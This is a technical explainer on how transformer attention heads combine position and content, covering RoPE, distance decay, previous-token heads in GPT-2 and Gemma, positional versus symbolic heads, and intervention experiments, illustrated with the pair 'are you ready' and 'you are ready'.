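The unit is active only at "you" in the question, where a pronoun follows an auxiliary. A head in the second layer could find that signal and copy it to "ready", where the model can use it to predict what comes next.

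This example illustrates what the architecture allows and is not a finding about any trained model. The unit would wrongly classify "so are you" as a question, and it would fail to detect "are the students ready" because the subject is not a pronoun. A model that handles English questions well must combine more than two neighbouring words or use a different method.

### Why distance decay does not explain RoPE

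A common explanation of RoPE's success is that rotation makes attention weaken with distance, which suits language because nearby words usually matter more. Su and colleagues made this argument, which doesn't involve exact offsets, when they introduced RoPE. *Beyond Sequential Distance* (2026) still describes the rotation as "strictly driving the attention magnitude to decay".

Su and colleagues derived an upper bound on the size of the dot product, and this bound tends to fall as distance grows. *CoPE* (2026) correctly states the property as a decline in the upper bound. The score itself can still rise with distance. In the worked example, it rises from 5.40 at distance 0 to 10 at distance 1, falls to −9.90 at distance 4 and rises again to 9.60 at distance 7.

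Barbero and colleagues proved two results against the explanation that attention scores decay with distance. First, for any nonzero query and any distance, some key gives the largest attention weight at exactly that distance. Turning the key forward by $r$ steps instead of one moves the peak to distance $r$. Second, if the entries of queries and keys are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, the expected score is zero at every distance, so it does not decay.

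The attention score decays with distance when the query and key start out aligned, for example when both consist entirely of ones. Their dot product is highest at distance zero, and rotation can only lower it. If the query and key start out misaligned, rotation can bring them closer together as the distance grows.

The explanation is still partly true for heads that match similar content. *CoPE* shows that the advantage of a similar token over a random one depends on $\sum_c \cos(d\,g_c)$, which tends to shrink with distance. Dawes and colleagues also argue that a preference for recent tokens works well in practice because it is a simple signal and recent words tend to be the most useful for predicting the next one. However, *HoPE* (2024) reports that attention in trained models decays locally but forms a U shape over the whole text.

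Decay would help tell "are you" from "you are" because it would make "ready" attend more to the nearer of the two words. Swapping them would then change the vector for "ready" even in the first layer. But decay alone cannot produce a previous-token head. In the "had had" example, a score that always falls with distance is higher for the second "had" itself than for the copy before it, so the previous token gets less than half the weight. RoPE can produce the head because its scores can rise between distance 0 and distance 1.

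### Models that rotate only some of the vectors

Barbero and colleagues also tested what happens without the slowest rotations. Their variant, p-RoPE, keeps a fraction $p$ of the rotation speeds, starting from the fastest, and leaves the remaining chunks unrotated, so that those chunks can match content at any distance. They trained models with 2 billion parameters and measured perplexity on two datasets:

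| Position code | Wiki | FlanV2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (NoPE) | 4.859 | 6.643 |
| p-RoPE, $p = 0.25$ | 4.530 | 6.511 |
| p-RoPE, $p = 0.75$ | 4.441 | 6.442 |
| RoPE | 4.463 | 6.443 |

Dropping the slowest quarter of the rotations did not hurt performance. The small improvement on the first dataset almost vanishes on the second, so it is weak evidence that p-RoPE is better. The result is still evidence against the idea that RoPE works because of long-range decay, since the slowest rotations are the ones that change over long distances.

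Recent models have taken the idea further. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes models in which every fifth or sixth layer is global and the rest are local, meaning that a token attends only to a window of recent tokens. The local layers use ordinary RoPE and the global ones use p-RoPE with $p = 0.25$. That setting did worse than full RoPE in the earlier test, but there it applied to the whole model. Kimi K3, another 2026 model, has no position code in its global layers, according to Dawes and colleagues.

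Dawes and colleagues explain how such global layers can still respond to distance. Suppose each token in a local layer averages over a window of 64 tokens. Neighbouring tokens share 63 of the 64 terms in their averages, tokens two apart share 62, and tokens 64 apart share none. The similarity of two vectors therefore falls steadily with distance, and a later global head can use it to favour recent tokens. In an untrained model without local layers, two tokens ten apart near slot 1,000 share 99% of their terms, so the distance signal almost disappears. In models of up to about 350 million parameters, they found the preference for recent tokens before training, and it strengthened during training.

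This signal is too coarse to separate adjacent words sharply. With a window of 64, the expected similarity before training is about 0.98 at distance 1 and 0.97 at distance 2. So in a model like Gemma 4, a head that attends to "are" because it comes directly before "you" is more likely to be in the local layers with full RoPE.

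## Measurements of position and content in trained heads

Trained models contain heads much like the previous-token head in the last section, whose weights were hand-picked. Researchers find them by examining a model's weights or recording where each head attends, without altering the model. These measurements show what a head can respond to and where it attends, but not whether the model's output depends on the head.

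### Early findings in BERT and translation models

In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) recorded the attention of all 144 heads in the base version of BERT on 1,000 passages from Wikipedia. Four heads put more than half of their attention, on average, on the previous token, and five put more than half on the next token. Seven of these nine heads are in the first six of BERT's twelve layers. In "are you ready", a previous-token head would carry information from "are" to "you". A next-token head would carry it from "you" to "are", which is impossible in a decoder because its tokens cannot attend to later ones.

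In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) studied the encoders of models that translate from English. They called a head positional if its largest attention weight fell on the same relative position at least 90% of the time. That position was always one token before or after the current one. In every positional head, the largest weight averaged more than 0.8. Voita and colleagues also traced the models' top predictions back through the network to estimate how much each head contributed, and positional heads mostly ranked among the highest.

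Other heads tracked grammar. In a model trained on film subtitles, one head attended from a verb to its subject 77% of the time, compared with 45% for a baseline that always guesses the most common distance between the two. For a model trained on WMT, a standard translation dataset, the figures were 45% and 35%. Voita and colleagues suspect that grammatical person explains the difference between the two models. First- and second-person subjects such as "I" and "you" make up 53% of subjects in the subtitles and 9% in WMT.

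Clark and colleagues found a BERT head that linked auxiliaries to their main verbs with 81.1% accuracy, compared with 71.5% for always choosing the next word. The next-word rule works for "you are coming" but fails for "are you coming", where inversion puts the subject between "are" and its verb. The head's score doesn't show whether it handles inversion, because it covers all the test sentences together, and they came from the *Wall Street Journal*, which contains few questions.

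A large attention weight can also have little effect on the output. In BERT's layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention goes to a marker that separates passages. Clark and colleagues estimated from gradients that changing this attention would barely affect the output, and suggested that heads attend to the marker when there is nothing useful to copy.

### The first layer of GPT-2

An attention pattern shows where a head attends but not why. A head may attend to the previous token because of its position or because the two tokens often occur together. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) separated these causes in GPT-2's first layer by analysing the weights alone.

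They began with the four terms that come from adding a position vector $p$ to a word vector $e$. GPT-2 also rescales each input vector and adds a constant to each query. With both steps included, the score is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}\left(\frac{e_i^T W e_j + e_i^T W p_j + p_i^T W e_j + p_i^T W p_j}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j} + \frac{b^T e_j + b^T p_j}{\sigma_j}\right)$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the entries of $e_i + p_i$, the vector $b$ comes from the constant in the query, and $W$ absorbs the fixed part of the rescaling. The two new terms don't depend on the token that is attending. One raises the attention scores of certain words for every query, and the other does the same for certain positions.

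The slot term $b^T p_j / \sigma_j$ rises almost steadily along the text. Since the causal mask hides all later tokens, this rise favors tokens near the current one. The position-with-position term oscillates, but it is also high near the current token. After the softmax, the sum of the two terms puts most of the weight on the last few tokens, and the oscillation almost disappears.

The word-with-word term differs between heads. GPT-2's tokenizer splits "sapiens" into "sap" and "iens". When the current token is "iens", head 7 (counting from 0) scores "sap" highest of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, followed by "Al", which would make "Aliens". Kamoda and colleagues tested how well each head's word scores pick out token pairs that are common in web text, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Head 7 averaged 0.88, while head 1 averaged 0.40 because it favours earlier copies of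 the current token.

GPT-2 was then run on web text as a check. At position 500, head 7 attended mainly to the nearest tokens, as expected from its position terms. Head 1 attended mostly to the current token, because its word term outweighs its position terms.

Head 7 probably links "are" and "you" in either order, since "are you" and "you are" are both common pairs, though Kamoda and colleagues did not test this pair. If it does, it could perform the first step of the two-layer path described in the previous section. Unlike the hand-built head in that section, it would respond to both nearness and familiar word pairs.

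Kamoda and colleagues also recalculated the attention weights with each term left out. Leaving out either of the two terms that compare a word with a position changed the weights less than leaving out the others, which agrees with the flat pattern Ke and colleagues saw for these terms in BERT. A first-layer preference such as "slot 2 favours 'are'" is therefore likely to be weak in GPT-2.

The first slot is an exception to the smooth pattern. Its position vector has an unusually large standard deviation, so dividing by $\sigma_1$ brings a negative score close to zero, above the scores of other slots. This extra attention could help to separate the two sentences only at the start of a text, where it would fall on "you" in the statement and on "are" in the question. As the text gets longer, nearby tokens outscore the first slot. Models also often attend to the first token when there is nothing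 to copy, as they do with BERT's separator.

### Positional kernels

The same idea gives a compact description of each head's preference for position. Suppose the key at slot $j$ is the sum of a position part $P_j$ and a content part $E_j$. The exponential of the score is then a position factor multiplied by a content factor, and the softmax of the position part alone is the head's positional kernel:

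$$\kappa_j = \frac{e^{q \cdot P_j/\sqrt{d_k}}}{\sum_m e^{q \cdot P_m/\sqrt{d_k}}}$$

In the first layer, the position part of a head's attention is the pattern the head would have if every slot held the same token. Rescaling the input makes the split between position and content approximate, but the scaling factor is nearly the same in every slot.

The heads in GPT-2's first layer have three kinds of kernel. Heads 3, 4 and 7 have local kernels that cover roughly the last five tokens. The kernels of heads 0, 1, 2, 6, 8, 9 and 10 fall off slowly, and those of heads 5 and 11 are nearly uniform. The shapes change little with the query, and a local kernel moves along the text with the current token.

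A kernel's effective token count is $1/\sum_j \kappa_j^2$. A kernel that spreads its weight equally over 50 tokens has a count of 50. The hand-built previous-token head, with weights of 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01, has a count of about 1.04.

Swapping two neighbouring words has little effect on a head that gives both positions nearly the same weight, so in the middle of a document only the three local heads could clearly distinguish "you are" from "are you" by position alone.

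In later layers, averaging the keys at each slot over about 500 texts gives an estimate of $P_j$. By this estimate, local kernels are most common in GPT-2's third and fourth layers, while the second layer has more slow and uniform ones. This may be because the third and fourth layers extract local grammar, but the kernels alone are not enough to confirm it. The estimate assumes that the average content is the same at every slot, which is no longer true once earlier layers have written information such as the number of the current sentence into the stream.

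### Rotation speeds in Gemma 7B

Attention scores in a model with RoPE can be split by rotation speed, one chunk at a time, although the model has no position vector to separate out. The part of the score from chunk $c$ is at most $|q_i^{(c)}|\,|k_j^{(c)}|$, the product of the two chunk lengths. Barbero and colleagues averaged these lengths over ten Shakespeare quotations to estimate which speeds matter in Gemma 7B, an open Google model with 128 chunks per head.

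In every layer, the slowest chunks were much longer on average than the others. Fast chunks had noticeable lengths mainly in the first and last layers. In the first layer, two of the 16 heads stood out for their use of the fast chunks, and both had purely positional attention patterns. Head 8 attended to the previous token and head 5 to the current one. Barbero and colleagues don't know why the model would learn the second pattern, since the residual stream already carries each token's information forward. Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results.

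A chunk's length only sets an upper limit on its effect, so a long chunk can still have a small effect. The attention patterns of the two heads are stronger evidence, because they match what fast rotation makes possible. Barbero and colleagues also found that the queries and keys in the positional heads were arranged very much like those in their construction for a previous-token head.

Another Gemma head combines position and content. In this head, a token directly after an apostrophe, such as "m" in "I'm", attends to the apostrophe, and other tokens attend to the start token. The head appears to use fast chunks to detect that the apostrophe is the previous token, and a band of slow chunks to attend to the start token. A head in which "you" attended to an auxiliary directly before it would also need to combine position and content, but Barbero and colleagues did not report one.

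In *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, Bento (2026) proposes a measure that needs no text at all. Let $R_d$ be the rotation that RoPE applies at distance $d$, and let $D$ contain the distances 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to the model's maximum text length. Bento defines

$$\rho = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{d \in D} \frac{\lVert W_Q^T (R_d - I)\, W_K \rVert^2}{\lVert W_Q^T W_K \rVert^2}$$

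where the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator measures how much rotation changes the QK circuit. If $\rho$ is zero, distance cannot affect the head's scores at any of the distances in $D$.

Bento compared $\rho$ with how strongly heads act as induction heads, which find an earlier copy of the current token and attend to the token that followed it. In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, the ten strongest induction heads were all among the 30% of heads with the lowest $\rho$. This is consistent with how induction heads work, since they match content regardless of its position. But $\rho$ measures a head's capacity to use position, so a head with a high value may still not use position on a given text. One would expect previous-token heads to have high values, but Bento did not test this.

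### Defining positional and symbolic heads

"Positional" has meant something slightly different in each of these studies. Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, gave the term an exact definition, along with its counterpart, "symbolic". Write $s_i(x, j)$ for the score that the query at slot $i$ would give to a vector $x$ standing at slot $j$, and let $\pi$ be any reordering of the earlier slots. On a given text, a head acts positionally at slot $i$ if, for every such reordering and every $j < i$,

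$$s_i(x_{\pi(j)},\, j) = s_i(x_j,\, j)$$

It acts symbolically if

$$s_i(x_j,\, \pi(j)) = s_i(x_j,\, j)$$

Under the first equation, a positional head gives a slot the same score whichever word fills it. Under the second, a symbolic head gives a word the same score in any slot. A head without a position code always acts symbolically on the vectors it receives. A previous-token head with identical keys for every token always acts positionally.

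Urrutia and colleagues proved that a head can be both positional and symbolic only if it gives all earlier tokens the same score. For example, suppose such a head scores the tokens before "ready" in "you are ready". Because the head is positional, replacing "you" with "are" in slot 1 leaves that slot's score unchanged. Because it is also symbolic, moving "are" from slot 1 to slot 2 leaves the score unchanged too. The head must therefore give "you" in slot 1 and "are" in slot 2 the same score.

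Their theorem extends this to heads that only come close to the definitions. For a query at the last slot, let $\lambda$ be its scores for the earlier tokens. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\lambda) \le \Delta_{\text{pos}} + \Delta_{\text{sym}}$$

Both quantities on the right are averages over all slots and reorderings. $\Delta_{\text{pos}}$ is the mean squared change in score when the word in a slot changes, and $\Delta_{\text{sym}}$ is the mean squared change when a word moves to another slot. If both are small, the scores vary little and attention over the earlier tokens is nearly uniform.

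Urrutia and colleagues call this an exclusion principle, but a head can belong to neither class. Gemma's apostrophe head, for example, responds to a particular token in a particular position.

### Swapping "you" and "are"

The definitions apply directly to the running pair when "ready" is the query, because "ready" is in slot 3 of both sentences. Suppose a head gives weights of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 to slots 1, 2 and 3 of the statement, and suppose that each word has the same value vector in both sentences. Before the output matrix $W_O$, the head computes the following sums:

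| Head | "you are ready" | "are you ready" |
|---|---|---|
| Purely symbolic | $0.2\,v_{\text{you}} + 0.7\,v_{\text{are}} + 0.1\,v_{\text{ready}}$ | $0.2\,v_{\text{you}} + 0.7\,v_{\text{are}} + 0.1\,v_{\text{ready}}$ |
| Purely positional | $0.2\,v_{\text{you}} + 0.7\,v_{\text{are}} + 0.1\,v_{\text{ready}}$ | $0.7\,v_{\text{you}} + 0.2\,v_{\text{are}} + 0.1\,v_{\text{ready}}$ |

The symbolic head's weights move with the words, so its output is the same in both sentences. Urrutia and colleagues proved this for every reordering of the tokens before a fixed query. The positional head's weights stay with the slots, so its output changes by $0.5\,(v_{\text{you}} - v_{\text{are}})$. This change would be zero only if the head weighted both slots equally or its OV circuit copied the same thing from both words.

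The assumption that value vectors are unchanged holds in the first layer with RoPE, but not with absolute position embeddings. It can also fail in later layers, where the vector at "you" may already contain information from "are". A purely symbolic head can then pass on a difference in word order that it could not have detected itself. It attends to "you" and copies the vector there in both sentences, but an earlier head has added information from "are" to that vector in only one of them.

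### Block-swap scores in Gemma, Qwen and Llama

No head in a trained model fits either definition exactly, so Urrutia and colleagues devised two scores to measure how close each one comes. They divided a text into blocks, averaged a head's attention over each block, swapped two blocks and measured the averages again. If the averages at the two places were $(a, b)$ before the swap and $(a', b')$ after it, then

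$$S_{\text{pos}} = \cos\big((a', b'), (a, b)\big), \qquad S_{\text{sym}} = \cos\big((a', b'), (b, a)\big)$$

Here cos is the cosine similarity of the two vectors. Each final score averages over many swaps and gives more weight to pairs of blocks that had very different amounts of attention.

For illustration, suppose the averages are 0.8 and 0.1 before the swap:

| After the swap | Positional score | Symbolic score |
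|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 and 0.8 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 0.45 and 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The lower score stays above zero even for a perfectly positional or symbolic head, unless one block gets all the attention. Cosine similarity also doesn't depend on overall size, so a head that attended to both blocks half as much after the swap would keep the same scores.

Urrutia and colleagues gave models texts that listed 256 people and their favourite colours, one pair per block, and ended by asking for one person's colour. They swapped nine evenly spaced blocks and measured attention from the final token. The models were the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and two sizes each of Qwen2 and Llama 3.2.

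In Gemma 2, heads in early layers tended to score as positional and heads in late layers as symbolic. Across heads, the two scores were negatively correlated, which is consistent with the theorem. When the question asked about the first person in the list, symbolic behaviour predominated in all the models. In Gemma 2, positional behaviour gradually took over as the person asked about moved from the start of the list to the end. The scores therefore describe a head on a particular input, and the same head can behave differently on another.

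Urrutia and colleagues also scored each rotation speed separately. Slow chunks tended to be symbolic and moderately fast ones positional. In some heads, the fastest chunks scored high on both, which means nearly uniform attention.

This seems to conflict with Barbero and colleagues' finding that Gemma 7B's positional heads relied on the fastest chunks, but the tests differ. The colour test measures attention to whole blocks, often far back in the text, and averaging over several tokens can hide changes from one token to the next. A previous-token head would put nearly all its weight on a word in the closing prompt, which the swaps don't move. Its score would depend on the little attention left over, so the colour test is weak evidence about the heads most likely to detect "are you".

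The shift from positional to symbolic heads in deeper layers matches the path suggested for questions, in which an early head records the previous word and a later one finds the mark by its content. This evidence is indirect, because the answers in the test were colours and it included no minimal pair of a question and a statement.

### Training heads with one rotation speed

To test whether rotation speed limits what a head can do, Urrutia and colleagues trained small models from scratch, each with one layer, one head and a single fixed rotation speed. Each text had 32 tokens followed by a query. In the index task, the query was a number and the model had to return the symbol in that slot. In the retrieval task, the query was a symbol and the model had to return the number paired with it.

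They proved that a purely symbolic head in a one-layer model cannot solve the index task, because reordering the earlier tokens changes the right answer but not the head's output. They also proved that a purely positional head cannot solve retrieval if no feed-forward network can correct its output.

In the matching training results, models with slow rotation, which makes neighbouring slots hard to tell apart, did poorly on the index task, and their accuracy was lowest for answers in the middle of the text. Models with faster rotation, which disturbs the match between identical symbols, did poorly on retrieval, and their accuracy was lowest for answers near the ends.

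In a third task, the model had to return the number paired with the last occurrence of a repeated symbol, so the head had to use both content and position. Models with a single rotation speed failed, while those with one unrotated chunk and one slowly rotating chunk succeeded. Recognizing an auxiliary directly before a subject also requires both content and position, though a model could divide that work between layers.

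These experiments show that the available speeds affect performance, but they show this only for one-layer models. The fastest speed in the main comparison was about 0.19 radians per token, far below the 1 radian per token of RoPE's fastest chunk. Urrutia and colleagues did not remove speeds from Gemma, Qwen or Llama, so the evidence linking speed to behaviour in those models is only correlational. In a follow-up, *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026) found that heads in a 12-layer model became clearly positional or symbolic as the model learned two artificial tasks.

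### Separate paths for content and position

Some models separate content from position by design. Multi-head latent attention, introduced in DeepSeek-V2, compresses each stream vector into a shorter vector $c$. The model computes the values and an unrotated part of the keys from $c$. The rest of each key comes directly from the stream, and RoPE rotates only that part. The main purpose of the compression is to save memory, since the model can store $c$ instead of full keys and values for every head.

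S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026), in *Through the Bottleneck*, trained a model of this kind with 114 million parameters and used probes to compare the contents of $c$ with those of the full stream. At layer 12, the probes had the following accuracy:

| Property | From $c$ | From the stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the token refers to a character | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| Part of speech | 89.1% | 97.5% |
| Which word or word piece the token is | 73.4% | 96.5% |
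| Position in the text, in 16 bins | 21.7% | 37.2% |

S and colleagues conclude that $c$ discards position and call the last result near chance, but chance is 6.25%, and the probe did more than three times as well. The vector still contains some information about position, though less than the stream does.

The probe also does not measure word order between neighbours. It measures roughly how far into the text a token is, which barely changes when "you" and "are" swap places. A mark at "you" that records "are" as the previous word would count as content, and it could pass through $c$ even if $c$ contained no slot numbers. Later heads could use the mark only if it survived compression, because their values come entirely from $c$. S and colleagues did not test for such a mark.

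Their model did have strong previous-token heads. On short stories, the top three, in layers 2, 3 and 10, put between 94.8% and 97.1% of their attention on the previous token. All the results come from a single training run, with no comparable model that used ordinary attention.

### Heads with more than one job

Even a clear attention pattern can be misleading, because the vector at a token may hold information from other tokens. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) present a tool for examining heads on ordinary text and apply it to Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic model. In a text about a trip to Zambia, one head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a", with a weight of 0.87. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08.

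An earlier head had caused this by attending from "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and writing information about Zambia into the residual stream at "a". The later head tends to link places that do not belong together, so it responded to that information and not to the word "a". Similarly, a later head might attend to "you" because of information that a previous-token head wrote there, and the attention pattern alone would not show this.

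Another early-layer head was already known from research on how the model tracks line width, where it attends from one line break to an earlier one. Luger and colleagues found that it also has two unrelated functions on ordinary text. It joins the parts of split words, attending from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability", and the parts of years, attending from "776" to "1" in "1776". The head's queries, keys and outputs formed a separate cluster for each function, which supports the view that the functions are distinct.

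Unexpectedly, the head attended strongly only when the year was from 1000 to 1986. Luger and colleagues found this limit only when they kept the sentence fixed and changed the year. Neither the attention patterns nor an analysis of individual examples had revealed it.

A label based on one task can also be too narrow. Earlier work had identified a head in the same model that selects answers to multiple-choice questions, but none of the head's strongest examples in ordinary text were multiple-choice questions. The head seems to find whatever the model has marked as relevant and is about to mention, though Luger and colleagues are not certain that this is all it does.

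A head that attends from "you" to "are" in "are you ready" might seem to detect questions when it is really joining common word pairs, as head 7 in GPT-2 probably does. Testing it on "so are you", and on other pairs of neighbouring words, would help distinguish between these explanations.

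## Interventions on the heads that record neighbouring words

To learn whether a model depends on a head, researchers have to change something inside the model and observe the effect. Such experiments have traced how GPT-2 small (2019) records at each token which token came before it. Newer work covers separate steps of this process in larger models. None of these experiments compares a question with its matching statement, so we have to infer how the results apply to a question like "are you ready".

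Heads have short names: L4H11 is head 11 in layer 4. Both numbers count from zero, so layer 4 is the fifth layer.

### A helix of position vectors

GPT-2 small has 1,024 learned position vectors, one for each position in its input. In *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix*, Adam Yedidia (2023) found that three dimensions account for about 90% of the variation among them. The vectors form a helix, a curve like a stretched spring, when plotted in those dimensions. Of nine GPT-2 models, all but GPT-2 XL had a clear helix. The word vectors lie mostly outside these three dimensions, so adding a word vector to a position vector hardly mixes the two.

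Each one-position step along a helix involves roughly the same turn and shift. A head could therefore find the previous token by turning the current token's position vector back one step, much as the hand-built heads do. In follow-up experiments the same year, Yedidia tested whether GPT-2 small works this way.

### Averaging the vectors and blocking attention

Yedidia replaced each of GPT-2's position vectors with the average of its group of ten neighbouring vectors, so that ten tokens in a row received the same one. The model's output hardly changed. In one prompt, the right continuation depended on the order of the words "apple" and "orange", and GPT-2 still gave it a probability above 99%. The attention patterns of three main previous-token heads, L2H2, L3H3 and L4H11, also stayed nearly the same. Performance began to break down only with groups of about 50 or 100.

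Within a group of ten, only the causal mask still gives the model information about order. The result shows that a trained model can locate neighbouring tokens without exact position vectors, as the theory of the mask allows. The vectors still matter, because each group kept its own average, which preserves its rough place in the text. Two first-layer heads, L0H4 and L0H7, however, depended on the exact vectors. Both have local positional kernels, which rely on differences between nearby positions.

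In another experiment, Yedidia left the position vectors unchanged and stopped every fifth token from attending to the token before it in layers 0 to 3. This disrupted the attention pattern of L4H11, although the edit did not change that head directly. L4H11 must therefore use information that earlier heads copy from the previous token. But the edit blocked all of that information, including the identity of the word, so it does not show which part L4H11 uses.

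### How the early heads find the previous token

To see what position information reaches later layers, Yedidia gave the model a text that repeated one word 1,024 times. Every slot holds the same word, so any differences between slots in the residual stream must come from position. At layer 2 these differences also form a helix, in nearly the same three dimensions as the original helix but with a different shape.

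Heads such as L2H2 read this later helix, which explains why averaging the input vectors harmed these heads so little. Averaging the later helix in groups of ten, just before L2H2, badly damaged its attention pattern.

L2H2 attends to the previous token by combining two effects. Near the current token, its scores rise with position. It also gives low scores to tokens that match the current one, above all the current token itself. The mask hides everything after the current token, so the previous token gets the highest score. The head does not search for the point one step back on the helix. Such a search would give neighbouring points almost equal scores because they are close together.

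Suppose, for illustration, that the score rises by 1 per slot and that the current token loses 3:

$$s_{ij} = j \ \text{ for } j < i, \qquad s_{ii} = i - 3$$

In a three-word text, softmax then gives these weights:

| Attending token | Weight on slot 1 | Weight on slot 2 | Weight on slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In slot 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | hidden by the mask |
| In slot 3 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.09 |

In both "are you ready" and "you are ready", the second token puts 0.88 of its attention on the first. Without the causal mask, it would put 0.87 on "ready", because later tokens score higher. The third token puts about twice as much attention on the second as on the first and itself combined, which is close to what Yedidia measured for L3H3 on ordinary text.

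This method can fail on repeated words. In "had had", a head that suppresses matches to the current token also suppresses the identical token before it. Yedidia saw such errors, but they would not affect "are you", where the two words differ.

Yedidia counted six early heads that work this way: L1H0, L2H2, L2H4, L3H2, L3H3 and L3H7. Five of them are in GPT-2's third and fourth layers, which also have the most local kernels, according to estimates from averaged keys.

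Other models can use position vectors more directly. *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head* examines a two-layer model that has attention but no feed-forward networks. When the model received position vectors without word vectors, head L0H3 put nearly all its attention on the previous token. When the model received both, the head split its attention mainly between the previous token and the start token.

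The position vectors alone could not make this head attend from the second position to the first. The model also failed to continue a repeated pair of tokens if the pair had first appeared at the start of the input. It gave the right token an average probability of 0.055 when the pair came after a start token, and about 0.000007 when nothing preceded it. An experiment that puts "are you ready" first, with no start token, may therefore test a case that such a model handles badly.

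### From "turtle" to "pirate"

L4H11 is much more precise than the early heads, giving the previous token about a hundred times as much attention as all other tokens combined. Its raw scores peak at the previous token, while the early heads' scores rise towards the current token and then dip. Averaging the later helix just before L4H11 did little damage, so the head must find the previous token mostly without it.

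Yedidia describes L4H11 as an aggregator that combines marks the six early heads leave in the residual stream. The experiments do not show what those marks contain. The early heads might, for example, copy the identity or position of "are" into the stream at "you", and L4H11 might then attend to the matching token.

To test what head L4H11 does, Yedidia used a prompt that led GPT-2 to repeat an earlier string in which "turtle" followed "ninja". GPT-2 assigned "turtle" a probability of 99%. Yedidia then changed the head's attention so that the token "pirate" attended to "ninja", and doubled the head's output. The probability of "turtle" fell to 26%, and that of "pirate" rose to 65%.

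The likely explanation involves induction heads, which continue repeated strings. After the edit, the stream at "pirate" wrongly recorded "ninja" as the previous word. The edit did not change the words or their position vectors, so the result is direct evidence that later layers can use a record of which word came before.

Without the doubling, however, the probabilities barely changed. Yedidia suspected that later layers were still using marks from the early heads. The edit shows that a strengthened mark can override the others, but it doesn't show how much the model normally relies on L4H11. The experiment also tested copying, and a model could use different heads to recognize grammar.

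### Position in the acronym circuit

García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) also intervened on GPT-2 small and found some of the same heads. In *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, they gave the model phrases such as "The Wreck Vibe Zipper (" and had it complete the acronym, here "WVZ". They built 800 acronyms from unusual combinations of nouns, so the model could not have memorized them.

García-Carrasco and colleagues used activation patching to identify a group of eight heads. Four of these, including L8H11, attend to the capital letter of the relevant word and copy it into the acronym. Three others, L4H11, L1H0 and L2H2, carry information forward from one word to the next and also appear in Yedidia's account. These three had small effects here, probably because the model could get the same information from the letters it had already written. When the researchers kept the eight heads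 intact and replaced the output of each remaining head with its average, the model performed at its normal level or slightly above.

When the model predicts the first letter of the acronym, it has no earlier letters to guide it, so it needs some way to tell which capital comes first. Swapping the position vectors of the first and third capitals hardly changed the attention of L8H11, a letter-copying head. The other letter-copying heads and other swaps gave similar results.

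García-Carrasco and colleagues then tested the share of attention that each token gives to the start token, a signal that comes from the mask. As in Kazemnejad and colleagues' construction for counting slots, this share generally falls along the text. If each token attended equally to itself and all earlier tokens, the share would be 1/3 for the first capital letter, in slot 3, and 1/7 for the third, in slot 7.

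The researchers exchanged the two capitals' attention to the start token in the heads where this mattered. When they also exchanged the position vectors, the average prediction for the first letter changed from the first capital to the third. Most of the change in L8H11's attention came from the start-token exchange, which altered only two numbers in each of those heads. Exchanging the position vectors alone had little effect, even though it would also have exchanged any part of the start-token signal that depended on them. Together, these results suggest that the mask is the main source of that signal, but they don't entirely rule out an influence from the words before each capital, which also differ.

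The effect was clear mainly for the first letter, and only when the first and third capitals swapped values. The signal therefore seems too coarse to separate neighbouring words such as "are" and "you". With equal attention, the start token would receive a weight of 0.0099 at position 101 and 0.0098 at position 102.

Models with RoPE might have a similar signal, because they too attend strongly to the first token. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) reports an experiment that rotated the first token's key as if the token were at a random later position. This did not substantially reduce attention to the first token in any of five models. That attention therefore depends little on the first token's own rotation, but the experiment did not test whether later heads use the attention to judge position.

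### Features that explain attention

Position is only part of what a previous-token head may respond to. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, introduced a method called QK attribution, which explains attention scores in terms of content. They first break each residual stream vector into features, which are directions that stand for recognizable properties of the text. If $u_a$ is the direction of feature $a$ and $f_a(i)$ is its strength at token $i$, the unscaled score becomes

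$$x_i^T W x_j = \sum_{a,b} f_a(i)\, f_b(j)\; u_a^T W u_b + \text{bias and error terms}$$

where $W$ is the QK circuit. Each term in the sum shows how much one feature at the attending token and one at the other token contribute to the score.

They applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku with the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The model predicts "Sally". First, a small group of heads attends from "Sally" back to the first "Aunt" and adds a feature meaning that the previous token was "Aunt". Most of the attention score comes from a match between "first name" features at "Sally" and "title preceding name" features at "Aunt". Later, heads at the second "Aunt" attend to "Sally" because it is a name, and in particular the name of an aunt or uncle.

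Kamath and colleagues tested the later step by weakening the "name of aunt or uncle" feature at "Sally", but only where it affected the attention scores of selected heads. The model stopped predicting "Sally" and gave generic aunt names instead, which shows that the feature helps determine where those heads attend. Kamath and colleagues did not report a similar intervention on the earlier step from "Sally" to "Aunt", so the evidence for that match is the breakdown of the attention scores.

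In a related example, later heads use a record of the previous word. When a text mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and ends with "Aunt Mary", features for "Mary" at the last token match a "token after 'Mary'" feature at "Sue". A model could use an "after an auxiliary" feature at "you" in the same way, but Kamath and colleagues did not look for one.

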